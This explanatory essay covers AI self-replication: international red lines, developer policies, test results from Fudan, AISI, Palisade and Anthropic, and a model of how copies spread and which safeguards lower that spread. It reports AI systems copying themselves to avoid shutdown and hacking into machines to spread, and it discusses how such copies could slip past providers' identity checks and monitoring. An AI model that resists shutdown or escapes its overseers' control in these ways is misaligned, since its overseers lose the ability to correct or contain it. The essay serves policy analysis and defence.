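The Asilomar principles called only for strict controls on systems that copy themselves. Researchers from China and the West proposed a stricter rule in March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

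The word "able" makes this a rule about capability, so a system could break it without ever copying itself. A developer could comply by building a model that lacks the skills to copy itself, or by confining a skilled model so that it cannot use them. Confinement is more realistic, because copying requires much the same skills as installing and running software, and customers want models that can do that.

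The word "assistance" is harder to apply. Read literally, it means an agent cannot start helpers, even within an approved limit, unless a person helps with each one. A sensible reading would allow a platform that people control to start the helpers on the agent's behalf.

Later texts focused more on behaviour. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a system's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example by replicating without explicit human approval. They did not prohibit such replication. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed "unauthorized self-replication" among the actions a system must not take. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and public figures called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes one proposed line as a ban on self-replication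 without explicit human authorisation.

None of these texts is binding. The most practical addition is the call in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. This would let a public body check systems against the red line and refuse approval.

### What law and company policies require

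The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as one possible source of systemic risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. This duty is weaker than a red line, because a developer could find that its model can copy itself and still release it with safeguards it considers adequate.

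Developers' policies seem to have moved away from the red line. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. The April 2025 version lists autonomous replication only as a research category, which means that OpenAI studies it but sets no threshold for triggering safeguards. Live in the Future, a blog very critical of both companies, claims that Anthropic treated the ability to self-replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards in 2023, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in late 2024 and dropped it in February 2026.

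OpenAI still has a threshold for cybersecurity, which could cover copies that spread by breaking into computers. But a copy can also run on computing power it has bought, which requires no break-in. A threshold for the whole process of self-replication would cover both routes, and the company would know in advance which result should lead to tighter security for the weights.

### What the tests found

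Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, ten times each, on copying themselves to another device. Eleven succeeded at least once. In the comparison they highlight, the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A model of the smaller size can run on a personal computer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported minimal risk. They used separate tasks that cover parts of the self-replication process, while the Fudan researchers tested the whole process with their own software around the model. The Fudan systems already had access to the target device, so their success shows that a model can copy itself to a machine it is allowed to use, but gives little evidence about whether it could gain access to new machines.

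The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test whether models can self-replicate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access.

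A system that passed each of four independent stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also warns that its tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tests behind that judgement are more than a year old, and later models are considerably more capable.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, tested hacking and self-copying together, and whether a copy could then make another. The success rates come from Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*.

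| Model | What it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

In one run, the smaller Qwen model received a single instruction and spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three steps, while the last copy was still working.

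In the test that produced the 81% figure, Claude installed another company's model because it does not have access to its own weights. Under the Fudan definition, that is not self-replication, so Live in the Future is wrong to argue from this figure that Anthropic's model could replicate itself four times out of five. The distinction would matter little to the owner of the computer, but it means the test did not examine Anthropic's control over Claude's weights.

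Anthropic published its own self-replication experiments on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete parts of the process but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, for which Anthropic had removed some security steps. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model spread another to all eight available machines in four out of five runs, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

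Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This is an extrapolation, and the company has not demonstrated the whole process on real devices that nobody had prepared. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also did not show models spreading through commercial data centres.

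### Whether any system has crossed the line

An earlier paper from the Fudan group claimed that AI systems had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". It tested two models, one of which succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* finds statistical gaps in the paper. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But the claim needed only one genuine success, so more trials would have made the estimate more precise without changing the conclusion.

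BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* raises the more serious objection that the models copied themselves because people told them to. An experimenter who asks for a copy has approved it, so the experiment can show capability but not disobedience. Evidence of capability is enough for a rule about what systems are "able" to do, but to show that a system had broken a rule against unauthorised copying, someone would have to observe it copying itself without being told to.

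There is much less evidence on whether models tend to replicate without being told to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had not yet found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to pursue its long-term goal. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning it would be shut down. Researchers constructed both situations, so they show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

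Security experts also doubt that the copying would work outside a laboratory. The Palisade researchers had planted weaknesses in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and told The Guardian that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less scary. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would attract attention. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes another expert, who says that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate and worries more about human attackers who use AI.

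These objections are strongest for large models on company networks and weaker for a model that runs on one graphics processor or a few television boxes, since hardly anyone monitors a television's network traffic. Small models are less capable, though, and Anthropic's tests found them unreliable.

The Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the probability of such an event is unknown but not zero. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malware has copied itself for decades, but an AI can also work out how to enter a device that its makers never considered.

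Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review covers systems up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade and Anthropic results. They also think such evidence can only improve so far, because no responsible researcher would release a self-copying system on the internet to see whether it spreads.

On present evidence, some open-weight models can copy themselves in weakly defended test networks when people tell them to. That crosses the Beijing line if "able" includes success under such easy conditions. No public evidence shows a system spreading through real networks without approval. Regulators should act before such evidence appears, because by then the copies would already be on those networks.

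### How copies spread

Whether a few unapproved copies become many depends mainly on R, the average number of further copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections.

If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

| R | Expected copies in the tenth generation | Expected total, including the original |
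|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | Keeps growing while R stays above 1 |

An R only slightly below 1 can still produce a lot of copies. At 0.99 the expected total is 100.

Luck matters when there are few copies. If R is 1.2 and copies multiply independently, following a Poisson distribution, a line started by one copy has about a 69% chance of eventually dying out. If ten copies escape, the chance that at least one line survives is about 98%. A developer that sees one escaped copy disappear without spreading therefore can't conclude that its safeguards keep R below 1.

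R measures growth per generation, so the speed of spread also depends on how long a generation takes. The Qwen model took about 54 minutes per step, so ten generations would take about nine hours. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic expects copies on cheap devices to be much slower, with parts of the process taking days. If a generation took three days, ten would take a month, which would leave people time to respond.

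In the tests, the smaller Qwen model succeeded in a third of its attempts. At that rate, a copy would need only about three attempts before removal to reach an R of 1. Real targets should be harder, but even if the success rate were a hundred times lower, about 300 attempts would be enough, and software can make those quickly. A low success rate therefore offers limited protection if nobody removes the copy.

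### What each safeguard does to R

Suppose an escaped copy tries to copy itself 4 times a day, 5% of its attempts succeed, and people remove the copy after 6 days on average. R is then 4 × 0.05 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows how safeguards could change this invented example.

| Safeguard | What changes | R | Expected total per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 | Keeps growing |
| Prior approval and limits on weights | Nothing for a copy that has already escaped | 1.2 | Keeps growing |
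| Checks by computing providers | Average success falls from 5% to 3% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Faster removal | Copies last 2 days instead of 6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Provider checks and faster removal | Both | 0.24 | 1.3 |

Prior approval works on the operator's own platform. If the platform starts no agent without an approved place in the group, R for unapproved copies there is zero. A copy on somebody else's computer does not need the platform's permission, so outside the operator's systems, approval reduces only the number of originals. Halving the originals halves the expected total if R is 0.5, but delays growth by about four generations if R is 1.2.

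Limits on access to the weights also work before a copy escapes. An agent that can't read its own weights can't take them with it, so its R as an independent copy is zero. If it copies the rest of its software, that copy still depends on the hosted model, which the developer can cut off. But a copy that has escaped with its weights already has what it needs to make another. The limits also do nothing for open-weight models, which include all the models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a developer should test whether a model can replicate before publishing them.

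Computing providers could refuse to run copies that an AI system makes of itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers verify customers' identities, log their usage, deny large amounts of computing power to unverified users and report suspicious activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says a provider could also automatically refuse to run a model that lacks approval, or shut out a customer after a tip from the police.

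The table assumes that half of the attempts are to rent computing power and half to take over other people's devices, and that providers stop 80% of the rental attempts. The average success rate then falls to 3%. If the copies only tried to take over badly secured devices, R would return to 1.2.

These proposals also target customers who use enough computing power to train frontier models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) acknowledges that its scheme would miss less advanced models that need little computing power, and argues that covering every model would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. A copy of a small model could stay below any such threshold. Identity checks might not stop it either, since passing them is one of the tasks in RepliBench. Providers would do better to also look for signs of copying,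 such as many new accounts that run identical software and pay from the same source.

Device owners and manufacturers can lower the success rate by fixing weaknesses. If this cut success from 5% to 4% in the example, R would fall to 0.96 and the expected total would be 25. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends such hardening but also wants people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

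Faster removal helps whether a copy rents its computer or hijacks it. In the example, R falls below 1 once people remove copies in less than five days on average. But a few long-lived copies can keep the average above that limit. If people remove 90% of the copies within a day but the other 10% last for 60 days on forgotten devices, the average lifetime is 6.9 days and R is nearly 1.4. Planners should therefore spend much of their effort on the devices that are hardest to reach.

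People also have to be able to remove copies as fast as a model makes them. After an alarm in September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run on its own computers. The Qwen model took only slightly longer to make its three steps across four countries. Whoever has the power to stop a run should therefore also be able to disable accounts, revoke credentials and disconnect machines, and agree with computing providers beforehand on how to reach them.

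If R stays above 1, an incomplete clean-up only delays the copies' return. If people remove 950 of 1,000 copies and R is still 1.2, the remaining 50 will grow back to 1,000 in about 17 generations. That takes 15 hours at the speed of the Qwen test, or seven weeks if each generation takes three days. People have to fix the weaknesses that the copies used before then, or they will have to repeat the clean-up.
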